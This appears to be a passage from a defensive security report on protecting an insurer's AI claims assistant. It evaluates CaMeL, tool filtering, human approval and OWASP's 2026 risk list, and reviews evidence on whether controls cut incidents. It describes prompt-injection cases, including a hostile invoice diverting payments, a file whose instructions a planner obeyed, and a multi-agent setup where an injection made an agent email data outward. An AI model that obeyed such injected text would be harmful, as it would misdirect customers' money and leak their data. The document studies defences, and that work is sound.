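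An insurer may lose less than these figures suggest. AgentDojo covers many unrelated tasks, while the claims assistant repeats one job, so an engineer could check the program once and reuse it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also find that the penalty for using their extended version is modest with the strongest models. Tallam and Miller warn that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, but that delay doesn't matter to someone waiting for a plumber's bill to be paid.

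The protection depends on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that alter the data an agent uses, such as an amount or a recipient, but do not try to give the agent new instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2.

| Set-up | Success rate of data attacks |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
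| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Strict mode also treats a step as untrusted if untrusted data determined *whether* it happens. This closes the gap, but the program above pays only if `covered` is true, which depends on the customer's email. Strict mode would therefore stop every payment or send it to a handler. An insurer can't avoid this, since a claim is by definition a payment that depends on what a customer says. With normal policies, the insurer can be certain about the account but has to accept some risk on the amount and the decision to pay. The £200 cap limits that risk.

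Some instructions defeat the separation altogether. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what the file says. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's planner, with policies switched off, wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. Asking an agent to pay a bill according to a document raises a similar problem, which CaMeL's developers say their system is not meant to prevent. If the insurer's standing request said "follow the payment instructions on the invoice", an agent that paid the stranger's account would be doing what it was asked, so the request should say "pay the account on the policy" instead.

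The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no security policies. One read a database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. An injection in the database then made the messaging agent email the data to an outsider. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. The 0.2 per cent figure may understate the risk, because the weakness is in the design and an attacker who knows about it can target it. An insurer that splits its assistant into a mail agent and a payment agent would need the separate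 channels.

Tallam and Miller identify further problems that no policy on tool calls would catch. CaMeL treats the first request as trusted and doesn't check the output that people read, so the handler's summary could repeat a sentence from the invoice telling her to forward the file somewhere. Information can also leak through the number of times a loop runs, an error or the time a step takes.

### Does a person catch what the software misses?

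CaMeL refers a step to a person when a policy doesn't allow it, the Rule of Two requires human supervision when an agent has all three properties, and the government guidance relies on human approval for high-impact actions. All three depend on the person noticing a bad request.

Asking users to approve an AI system's actions may not reliably prevent unsafe ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user can miss data hidden in an outgoing email in invisible characters. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations, and he gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller draw on earlier research into security fatigue and propose letting low-risk steps through automatically, asking for a light confirmation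 of medium-risk ones, and keeping the strictest approval for actions such as bank transfers.

These are good arguments, but they rest on experience with other kinds of warning. None of the three works measures how many harmful agent actions a reviewer approves, so an insurer can't tell whether a handler stops 99 per cent of hostile payments or 60 per cent. Nagaraja and Bahsi's score for human approval doesn't help, because they set it by judgement.

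The insurer can measure how often its handler misses a wrong account number. Once a day, software could add a fake payment with the wrong account number to her queue, and cancel it if she approves it. If she caught all 60 fakes in three months, the insurer could be fairly confident that she misses fewer than one in twenty, because someone who missed one in twenty would catch 60 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. The test would have to continue, since a handler who has just started the job, or knows that a test is running, is probably more careful than usual. The test would also show whether a different screen helps, such as one that displays the two account numbers side by side.

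### How much evidence each recommendation has

| Recommendation | Evidence | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mark off untrusted text or repeat the instructions | Works against fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time |
| Train the model to resist injections | Works against fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks succeed at least 96% of the time |
| Filter incoming text | Works against fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks succeed 71% to more than 90% of the time |
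| Have a second model watch the agent's behaviour | AlignmentCheck cut successful attacks by 84% on recorded runs | One type of fixed attack |
| Select the tools before reading untrusted text | Cut attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5% in 2024 | Fails if the task needs the same tools as the attack |
| Separate planning from untrusted data and track values | No successful attacks in several tests with policies on | Normal policies let altered data through, and strict ones block much useful work |
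| Check each tool call against written rules | Follows from how the software works | Only as good as the rules |
| Ask a person to approve | Argument and analogy | The miss rate is unknown until the insurer measures it |

Tool selection worked well in AgentDojo because many tasks only needed to read data, while the attacker needed to send something. In 17 per cent of the pairs, however, the tools for the task were also sufficient for the attack, so restricting the tools could not block the attack. The insurer's claims assistant has the same problem because it needs the payment tool for honest claims.

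Written rules are deterministic, so a success rate isn't the right way to judge them. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents software that allows a tool call, denies it or sends it to a person, but reports no attack tests. The lack of tests is a reason to check the software for bugs before relying on it, for instance by replacing the model with a script that follows every instruction, as in the test for AC-06.

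Singapore's register makes markers and injection filters compulsory, but not the separate payment program or the model that extracts fields from an invoice. The evidence doesn't match those priorities. An insurer with time for only two of the four before launch should build the payment program and the extraction model, and add the markers and the filter afterwards.

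## OWASP's 2026 risk list: expert votes checked against 6,639 incidents

The laboratory tests show that a determined attacker can get past most filters. They don't show how often anyone attacks a working system this way, or whether the insurer should worry more about another risk, such as an assistant that gives wrong answers with no attacker involved. OWASP, the security non-profit, ranks such risks in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when it first appeared in 2023. OWASP (2026) released the third edition on 3 August and, for the first time, checked its experts' vote against records of real incidents.

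### The 2026 list

The table lists the risks in their new order, with a main measure against each. Most of its content comes from two security companies' accounts of the document, Respan (2026) and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Assume it will succeed, and limit what the model's output can reach |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Classify and redact data in every channel, including logs and tool requests |
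| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Remove tools, functions and permissions the job doesn't need |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Verify signatures and hashes of models and components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Check data wherever the system takes it in or reuses it |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cap spending and the agent's steps as well as the number of requests |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Verify claims against an authoritative source before acting on them |
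| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Keep secrets out of the prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Enforce access rights during retrieval |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Treat output as untrusted before a browser, database or other program uses it |

Hidden context exposure, formerly called system prompt leakage, now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the application adds to the prompt without showing the user. OWASP added several newer attacks to existing entries instead of creating thin new ones. Prompt injection, for example, includes instructions hidden in images or audio, which could also reach the claims assistant through a customer's photograph of her wet floor.

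The list's largest drop, five places for improper output handling, is misleading. OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, and Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it became more urgent. The image link that could carry customer data out of the handler's browser belongs under this entry. The ranking reflects how serious a risk is across the industry, not how much work it takes to fix in one system, so an insurer that started at the top and stopped at number five would leave this vulnerability open even though it is one of the easiest to fix.

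### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read them, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The team therefore set aside 1,075 records, or 14 per cent. The vote by hundreds of practitioners counts for three quarters of an entry's final position and the incidents for one quarter:

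score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

The project leaders gave the vote a weight of 75% and the incident data 25% because they didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs and Respan report the weights but no scores for individual entries, so this example uses invented scores from 0 to 100. Suppose misinformation scores 20 in the vote and 90 in the data, for a combined score of 15 + 22.5 = 37.5. Another entry scores 35 in the vote and 25 in the data, for a combined score of 26.25 + 6.25 = 32.5. Misinformation would rank above that entry, but still well below anything the voters put near the top.

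Misinformation moved similarly. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation finished seventh. The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency. Unbounded consumption rose mainly because of the vote, according to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but by incident count alone it would not have made the top ten. To finish first anyway, it needed a big lead among the voters. The formula gives the size of that lead. Prompt injection beats sensitive information disclosure only if

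vote lead > (incident deficit) / 3

If disclosure scored 90 in the incident data and prompt injection 15, prompt injection would trail by 75 points and have to lead the vote by more than 25 to overtake it. Averaging ranks would probably not have produced the published order. Prompt injection would average at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while disclosure, where vote and data agreed, would average about 2 and take first place. So the team presumably combined scores of some kind, and prompt injection must have been far ahead of everything else in the vote.

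In OWASP (2026), an announcement from September, Wilson describes the method as "testing" the community's expertise against incidents. But the incident data carries only a quarter of the weight, so it can move an entry a few places but can hardly overturn a strong consensus. The project also interprets the two big disagreements between the votes and the data in opposite ways. It takes the many misinformation incidents as a sign that voters underestimated that risk, and the few prompt-injection incidents as a sign that the data understates the risk of prompt injection. Both readings could be right, but the second needs an independent reason to distrust the data.

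### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP's reason is what it calls the *defence effect*: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). On this view, it would be a mistake to relax defences against prompt injection just because few incidents are recorded.

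This is plausible, since filters do stop many unsophisticated attacks. But this explanation could fit almost any low count, including the count for a risk that really is small. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, better detection can't be what keeps the count down. Defences could still explain the low count if companies limit what a model can do after a successful injection, because an injection that achieves nothing leaves no incident to report. However, excessive agency ranks high in the same incident data, which suggests that many companies have not set such limits.

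Some security companies draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) takes the low count to mean that "the defenses are working", and Citadelo writes that exploitation in production is becoming rarer. A count for one period can't show a trend, and nobody has published how many attacks the defences stopped.

*Under-reporting* would produce the same low count. If the hostile invoice worked and the claims assistant paid £200 to a stranger, the insurer might not notice, and if it did, it would probably record the payment as fraud. It would have little reason to report the incident to a vulnerability database, because those databases mostly list flaws in software that others also use, and the insurer built this assistant for itself. EchoLeak has a public record because a security company found the flaw in a widely used product and told the vendor.

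A third possibility is that the databases record software flaws rather than attacks. Wilson complained about this before the 2025 edition, saying that the descriptions in the public CVE register were poorly suited to the risks of language models, according to malware.news.

The best evidence comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), which examines 295 security advisories that mention language-model components. The advisories were published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Each describes a flaw in a software package and usually labels it with a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming errors. Nearly all the flaws were of familiar types, such as letting an outsider's text run as a command. The advisory format doesn't record whether a language model was involved.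 For example, a flaw in the package spacy-llm is correctly labeled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack travels through a prompt template.

Shifat and colleagues then drew 100 advisories at random from those that affect packages for language models or packages often used with them. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory using the categories in OWASP's 2025 list.

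| Category | Share of the 100 advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44% |
| Excessive agency | 20% |
| Prompt injection | 18% |

Prompt injection came third when people read the advisories and labelled them by hand. With only 100 advisories, its true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 27 per cent, but even 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with a rank outside the top ten. The difference may arise because Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory, and 37 of the 100 needed more than one. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label, they may have counted an injection that ended in a data leak only as a leak.

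The two results aren't directly comparable. Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source packages, which helps explain the large share for supply chain. Their labels describe how somebody *could* exploit a flaw, not whether anyone did. OWASP's collection is far larger and includes harms as well as flaws. Still, the comparison shows that the labelling method could account for a good part of the low count, even if defences had no effect.

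The choice of databases may also explain the result for misinformation. A vulnerability database would not normally record a chatbot giving a customer wrong advice, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the database of AI harms. False answers are also easier for customers or journalists to notice than successful injections, which may look like normal activity.

The last explanation is *classifier error*. A short record that an assistant "sent customer records to an external address" could describe an injection, a wrong permission or a mistake. Shifat and colleagues' two annotators agreed well but not perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and they could discuss the hard cases. If the classifier often confused injections with their consequences, it would rank prompt injection too low. The 1,075 records without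 enough detail could have the same effect if injections are harder to describe than other incidents.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Each predicts something different, however, so better data could separate them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defence effect | Similar systems with weaker defences suffer more successful injections | Attempts and successes per system, with a record of its defences |
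| Under-reporting | Companies know of many injections that no public database contains | Confidential incident reports or insurance claims, compared with the public records |
| Databases record flaws, not attacks | The ranking of prompt injection differs greatly between types of database | Separate rankings for the vulnerability databases and the AI-harm database |
| Classifier error or single labels | People find many more injections in the same records | A random sample labelled by hand, with several labels allowed |

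OWASP could produce the last two from records it already has. If two people labelled 400 randomly chosen records and found injections in 10 per cent of them, the true share would be within about three percentage points of that figure. The sample should include some of the 1,075 records the team set aside.

The first row is harder because it needs a denominator. You can't tell from a count of incidents alone whether an attack is rare but usually works or common but usually fails. OWASP's older list for web applications has a denominator, the number of applications tested. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* explains that the team calculated how many of those applications had at least one flaw of each type.

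Even with a denominator, the incident data would be biased. Miessler, who has led an OWASP project, called the data behind earlier OWASP lists highly skewed, because each company that submitted data looked for the flaws that suited its business and training. The 2026 team avoided that problem by using public databases, but these are biased towards what researchers like to look for and what companies are willing to admit.

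The choice between explanations matters most to the insurer when it is setting a budget for filters. If defences are keeping the count low, cutting that budget would lead to more successful attacks. If the count is low because injections are recorded under other names, the record is little evidence for or against filters. Under both explanations, the low count is a poor reason to remove safeguards.

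### Assuming that the model will be fooled

OWASP's central advice, which doesn't depend on the count, is to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with care. The project no longer believes this. It still recommends filters, but Citadelo notes that they are now a lower priority.

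Most of the work falls under excessive agency, which OWASP traces to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises email. It only needs to read mail, so the ability to send mail is excess functionality. Its permissions are too broad if it can send as any user, and it has too much autonomy if it sends without asking anyone.

The claims assistant needs to send email, so the insurer can't remove that tool. But the tool that reads the mailbox shouldn't also be able to delete or forward messages, which general-purpose email connectors often allow. A token limited to one open claim and a separate payment program address the other two causes. A useful test of the result is how much data a fooled agent can reach. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that what would have been a breach becomes just an entry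 in the logs if the agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database.

The same assumption applies to the standing instructions. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, reports the advice to assume that attackers can discover hidden context, to keep passwords and tokens out of it, and never to make it the only place where a rule is enforced. If the insurer's instructions include the £200 limit and a customer gets the assistant to reveal it, the payment software still enforces the limit, but a dishonest customer now knows to invent repairs that cost £195. The insurer should therefore keep its criteria for spotting suspicious claims out of the instructions and run those checks in a separate program.

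Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. He said companies therefore need both caps on what an agent consumes and a circuit breaker, a program that halts the agent when its consumption becomes abnormal.

Containment is less effective against misinformation. OWASP recommends a claim-check-act pattern, which puts a check between producing an answer and acting on it. The insurer's software can check that a policy is in force and covers leaks. It can't easily check whether the dishwasher leaked suddenly, which the policy might cover, or slowly over months, which it might not.

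Refusals are a bigger gap, because the payment rules apply only when money moves. If the assistant wrongly tells the customer that her policy doesn't cover the floor, she may give up. The insurer could let the system pay small claims automatically but send every refusal to a handler. That would take staff time, but a person would then review the decisions where software limits can't help.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the advice in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves slightly differently each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. He also objects to the high rank of excessive agency, arguing that an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own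 security gaps.

His argument has some force for a general-purpose agent that writes and runs code, but it is weak for payments. The payment software can compare two account numbers without predicting the model's behaviour, and even quick feedback would reach the insurer only after the money had gone. Feedback is more useful for errors that fixed rules miss, such as wrong refusals, because a monthly review of customer complaints might reveal a pattern.

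### The list for agents and the Agent Control Standard

OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first released in December 2025. According to the 2026 edition of the older LLM list, the LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the Agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems.

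The claims assistant is an actor on all three counts. But excessive agency, one of its most important risks, is on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the other list. OWASP acknowledges that many real incidents fall on the boundary and advises people to read both. Mend.io suggests a more practical approach, which is to ask whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The claims assistant can write to the case notes, customers' inboxes and, through the payment system, other people's bank accounts. Knowing this helps the insurer decide where to put limits more than deciding which list applies does.

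Both lists describe risks, while the Agent Control Standard (ACS) covers how to enforce rules as an agent runs. OWASP announced in September 2026 that the project had received the standard as a donation, and presented it as extending its existing guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* says the standard is needed because companies can't rely on agents that work as black boxes across their cloud services and their own machines. A common standard could save the insurer work if the makers of agents and policy engines adopt it. The praise in the announcement comes partly from WitnessAI, a security company and new sponsor, and isn't evidence that the standard stops attacks.

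### From a ranking to a set of controls

A ranked list of risks is difficult to audit against because it names problems, such as "excessive agency", rather than controls a company can implement. An auditor can check a control, for example by testing whether the payment software rejects unknown accounts. Respan notes that OWASP describes its documents as awareness and guidance, not requirements, though auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

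OWASP has changed its numbering again, which makes this harder. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, and a supplier that answered a security questionnaire last year probably used the old codes. Cyber Security News's coverage of the new edition still lists unbounded consumption under its old number, LLM10.

OWASP has responded with more mappings. The 2026 document replaces the links under each entry with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each. Invicti lists the nine, which include MITRE's catalogues, two NIST documents on AI risk and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. SP 800-53, the catalogue that the insurer's auditor uses, isn't among them. In September, OWASP released a separate Crosswalk that connects its risks to security, governance and compliance frameworks. These documents make relevant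 controls easier to find, but they have the usual limits of a crosswalk.

Respan, which sells security testing, recommends identifying the feature that exposes the system to each risk, then testing that feature. For vector weaknesses in the claims assistant, that would be the index of old emails, which the insurer could test by using one customer's access rights to search for another customer's claim. For excessive agency, it would be the payment tool. Poisoning of the downloaded model is hard to test because the insurer has no access to the training data, and ordinary tests may miss a hidden trigger. Respan advises reporting such a risk as untested, not as passed.

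## Whether organisations that follow the guidance have fewer incidents

The insurer can test one control within minutes by submitting a forged invoice to its payment software. Its managers can't learn from that test whether companies that follow a whole blueprint have fewer incidents than companies that don't, which is what they most want to know before they pay for months of security work.

To find out, a researcher would count incidents over the same period at many organisations that had adopted a blueprint and many that hadn't. She would need to adjust for size, because a large insurer has more systems that can be attacked, and for exposure, because an assistant that reads strangers' email faces attacks that an internal search tool doesn't. Detection is the hardest difference to adjust for, because organisations can report only the incidents they notice, and those that follow good security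 guidance notice more.

A search found no study of whether organisations that follow an AI security blueprint have fewer incidents, though one may exist. The closest work on AI, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), links 320 recorded incidents to 47 AI vendors and compares the subjects of those incidents with those in the vendors' policies on reporting flaws. This can show that a policy overlooks a common problem, but not whether vendors with better policies have fewer problems. Chang and colleagues compared frameworks only by the risks they cover.

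Researchers have studied ordinary security guidance for longer than the AI blueprints, and its controls overlap with much of what they recommend for servers, logins and networks.

### Cyber Essentials and its insurance claims

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that use five basic types of security control, such as firewalls and timely software updates. At the lower level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers, while the higher level adds a test of its systems by an assessor.

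The evidence comes from insurance claims. The NCSC (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with Cyber Essentials certification were 60 per cent less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Pye Tait Consulting produced for the UK's science and technology department, reports 80 per cent fewer claims among certified organisations than among uncertified holders of the same policy, based on 2022 data. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W on the NCSC's site, puts the figure at 92 per cent by late 2024. The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, relied on the 92 per cent figure when she said in an anniversary speech, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

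These figures are encouraging, but they changed too quickly to reflect the controls alone. Going from 60 to 92 per cent fewer claims means that certified firms' claim rate fell from 40 to 8 per cent of other firms' rate, a fivefold improvement in about two years. Yet Anne W writes that the basic set of controls has stayed the same since the launch. Something else probably changed, such as the mix of certified firms or the group they were compared with.

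The difference between the 2022 and 2024 figures could also be due to chance. Anne W doesn't give the number of firms or claims, and cyber claims can be rare. The insurer At-Bay reported a baseline frequency of 0.12 per cent in one study. At that rate, 10,000 firms would make about 12 claims. If the same number of certified firms made one claim, that would be 92 per cent fewer, and if they made five, it would be 58 per cent fewer. Four claims would therefore account for almost the whole difference between the two years' figures.

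The 92 per cent figure comes from the provider of a free insurance policy that accompanies certification. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, an organisation qualifies if it is based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, has a turnover under £20 million, certifies the whole organisation and opts in. The policy covers up to £25,000. Firms without a certificate don't get the free policy, so those in the comparison group presumably got their cover elsewhere. A firm that pays for insurance may expect trouble, and is more likely than one with a free policy to remember that it can claim.

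The policy also excludes the kind of loss that worries the insurer most. CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, a page by a company that sells certification, lists money stolen electronically or through cyber fraud among the exclusions. If the hostile invoice tricked a small firm's assistant into paying £200 to a stranger, the firm could not claim for the loss itself.

Self-selection is another difficulty. At the end of February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, less than 1 per cent, held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. The holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 3.7. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme,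 and DSIT acknowledges that they may be more predisposed to good security. The certificate itself could therefore make little difference even if the controls work well.

One bias would instead make the scheme's controls look less effective than they are. Some firms without a certificate have similar controls, and 13 per cent of those surveyed had used the scheme's published guidance.

DSIT also cites earlier research by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a later paper by Such and colleagues reached a similar number using four invented firms and 200 known vulnerabilities drawn at random. Of these vulnerabilities, 137 could affect at least one of the firms, and on paper the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5 per cent of those. The calculation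 assumes that firms install patches on time, and it counts every vulnerability equally, although attackers exploit only about 5 per cent of them. SAFE-AI also matches an attack to a list of controls on paper, and the match is similarly weak evidence about real incidents.

### Insurers' studies of individual controls

A certificate covers several controls. Insurers can also check which individual controls are associated with fewer claims, because they know a good deal about their customers' systems and learn about their losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that link controls to real incidents or losses.

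The insurance broker Marsh compared customers' questionnaire answers with their claims. In the table, a factor of 2 means that organisations with the control were half as likely to claim. The last column gives a comparable measure for the claims assistant.

| Control | Factor in Marsh's study | Comparable measure for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or closing what a system doesn't need) | 5.58 | Close every unused port and service on the model server |
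| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 | Restrict and record administrators' logins |
| Monitoring of computers and servers | 2.23 | Watch the agent's machine for signs of an intruder |
| Security training | 1.76 | Teach handlers to check payees |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | Screen the claims mailbox for malware |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | Require a second proof of identity when staff log in |

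Marsh looked at each control separately, so a very well-managed firm with all six controls would improve the score of every one. This can be misleading. In another study in the review, ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for victims without it. A second login step doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably also better prepared to recover.

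The score of 1.44 for multi-factor authentication is surprisingly low. It corresponds to about 30 per cent fewer claims, whereas Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99 per cent. Both results may be right, because staff can leave some accounts unprotected, attackers can enter by other routes, and the larger firms that Marsh works with may face more skilled criminals. AI defences could likewise be less effective across a company's full set of systems than in a laboratory test, even without an adaptive attacker.

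Several studies found that organisations with less exposed to the internet have fewer incidents, and so do those that install patches quickly. This agreement makes both results more convincing. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and that a single unresolved critical vulnerability was associated with a 33 per cent higher likelihood of a claim. These results support the firewall rule and the quick updates for the insurer's model server. None of the 18 studies tests a control designed for prompt injection.

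The evidence in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also suggests that how well a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one. This is a problem for any study that divides companies into those that follow a blueprint and those that don't, because companies with the same controls on paper can differ widely in practice. The review's conclusion that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk seems a little strong, though, because a mandate could also set a patching deadline or require a test.

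### Why firms with more controls report more incidents

Some studies find that better-protected organisations have more incidents. In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show how simple statistics can produce this result even when security works. The usual mistake is to ignore how many attackers a firm attracts and how much it exposes to them. When researchers account for both, indicators of good security help explain which firms escape compromise, especially when studies combine several of them.

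Surveys that ask about security controls and incidents at the same time can also mislead. Companies often buy security after an attack, so these surveys will find controls and incidents together. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, describe two studies of US hospitals. In one, hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. The other took account of timing and found that hospitals that had invested *before* a breach were less likely to suffer a later one.

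Gandal and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem for a whole economy. Israel's statistics bureau surveyed 2,500 private firms in 2020 and 2021, and 2,020 replied, an unusually high share, because the law required an answer. The researchers used the 993 firms that knew of a June 2017 government directive on cyber security. The survey listed twenty controls and asked whether the firm had needed to handle an attack in the past twelve months, and 46 per cent had.

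In an ordinary regression, each additional control went with a 2.3-percentage-point *higher* chance of an incident. The researchers then used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how many controls a firm has but should affect incidents only through those controls. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the directive. The directive was already two years old when the survey period began, so most firms that followed it had probably done so before the incidents occurred.

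The method can be sketched with simple averages. Firms that had implemented the directive had 15.8 controls, and the others 14.7. Of the first group 42 per cent had an incident, and of the second 49 per cent. If the extra controls explain the whole difference, the effect of one control is

(0.42 − 0.49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −0.06

or six percentage points fewer incidents. The full calculation, which adjusts for size, industry and use of the internet, gives 4.7 points. Gandal and colleagues also estimate the effect of adopting all six of the most basic controls, including strong passwords, updates and encryption. For large firms with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online, the chance of an incident falls from 80 to 42 per cent.

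This is among the best evidence that security guidance works, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated fall of 38 points has a standard error of 22, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The method also magnifies a small difference. Implementing the directive lowered incidents by about 6 points and raised the share of firms with all six controls by about 15, and the estimate of 38 comes from dividing the first number by the second.

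The result also depends on the assumption that implementing the directive reduces incidents only through the listed controls. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm and consider the assumption reasonable. But a vigilant firm probably also patches faster and checks its settings more often, which a list of yes-or-no controls doesn't capture. If so, part of the benefit attributed to the six controls comes from good management. The researchers, however, expect the true effect to be larger than their estimate, because some firms may have implemented the directive only after an attack.

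The outcome is also not quite what the insurer needs, because the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported harm. The survey also excluded the financial sector, which has its own regulators.

Detection causes a further distortion. In an earlier version of the paper, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), the researchers note that firms that invest less in security may not know that anyone has attacked them. The effect could be large for AI systems, because so many blueprints recommend logging and monitoring. Consider two hypothetical insurers with similar claims assistants:

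| | Keeps few logs | Compares payments with bank statements every night |
|---|---|---|
| Successful injections in a year | 10 | 5 |
| Share that staff notice | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents reported | 2 | 4 |

The second insurer is twice as safe but reports twice as many incidents. A survey would make its nightly check look harmful.

Confounding can also make a control look more effective than it is. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) examines companies that host many websites on shared machines. In a simple model, companies with more outdated sites had more abuse, but the apparent benefit of patching was spurious once the model accounted for how complex the websites were. Complex websites are riskier for reasons other than patching. The number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only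 another 3 per cent.

The security company Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* (2026) counts the months in which each customer's systems showed signs of an advanced attack. Customers with few attacks and little exposure averaged 2.9 such months, and those with many attacks and high exposure averaged 9.6. Among customers under heavy attack, those with lower exposure had about 30 per cent fewer such months. Because attackers' interest affects an organisation's record, comparing an insurer, which is an attractive target, with a garden centre would be a poor way to judge the insurer's controls.

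### What the AI breach surveys counted

Surveys about AI breaches are newer, and companies that sell security often quote them as evidence for access controls. IBM (2025) reported that 13 per cent of the organisations in its annual study had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls. The study covered 600 organisations, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. The 97 per cent is therefore a share of about 78 organisations, about two of which had proper controls.

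The figure is the share of breached organisations that lacked access controls, so it does not show that these controls prevent nearly all AI breaches. To estimate how much the controls reduce its chance of a breach, the insurer also needs P, the share of all organisations with AI systems that lack access controls.

Suppose N organisations use AI and B of them have an AI breach. Those without controls number P × N and have 0.97 × B of the breaches. Those with controls number (1 − P) × N and have 0.03 × B. Dividing the first group's breach rate by the second's gives the *relative risk*, in which N and B cancel out:

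relative risk = (0.97 / 0.03) × ((1 − P) / P)

A relative risk of 2 means that organisations without controls are twice as likely to have a breach as those with them. At 1, the two groups are equally likely to have a breach, and below 1, organisations with controls are more likely to have one.

IBM's 2026 study provides a second figure for the same calculation. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that 92 per cent of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls.

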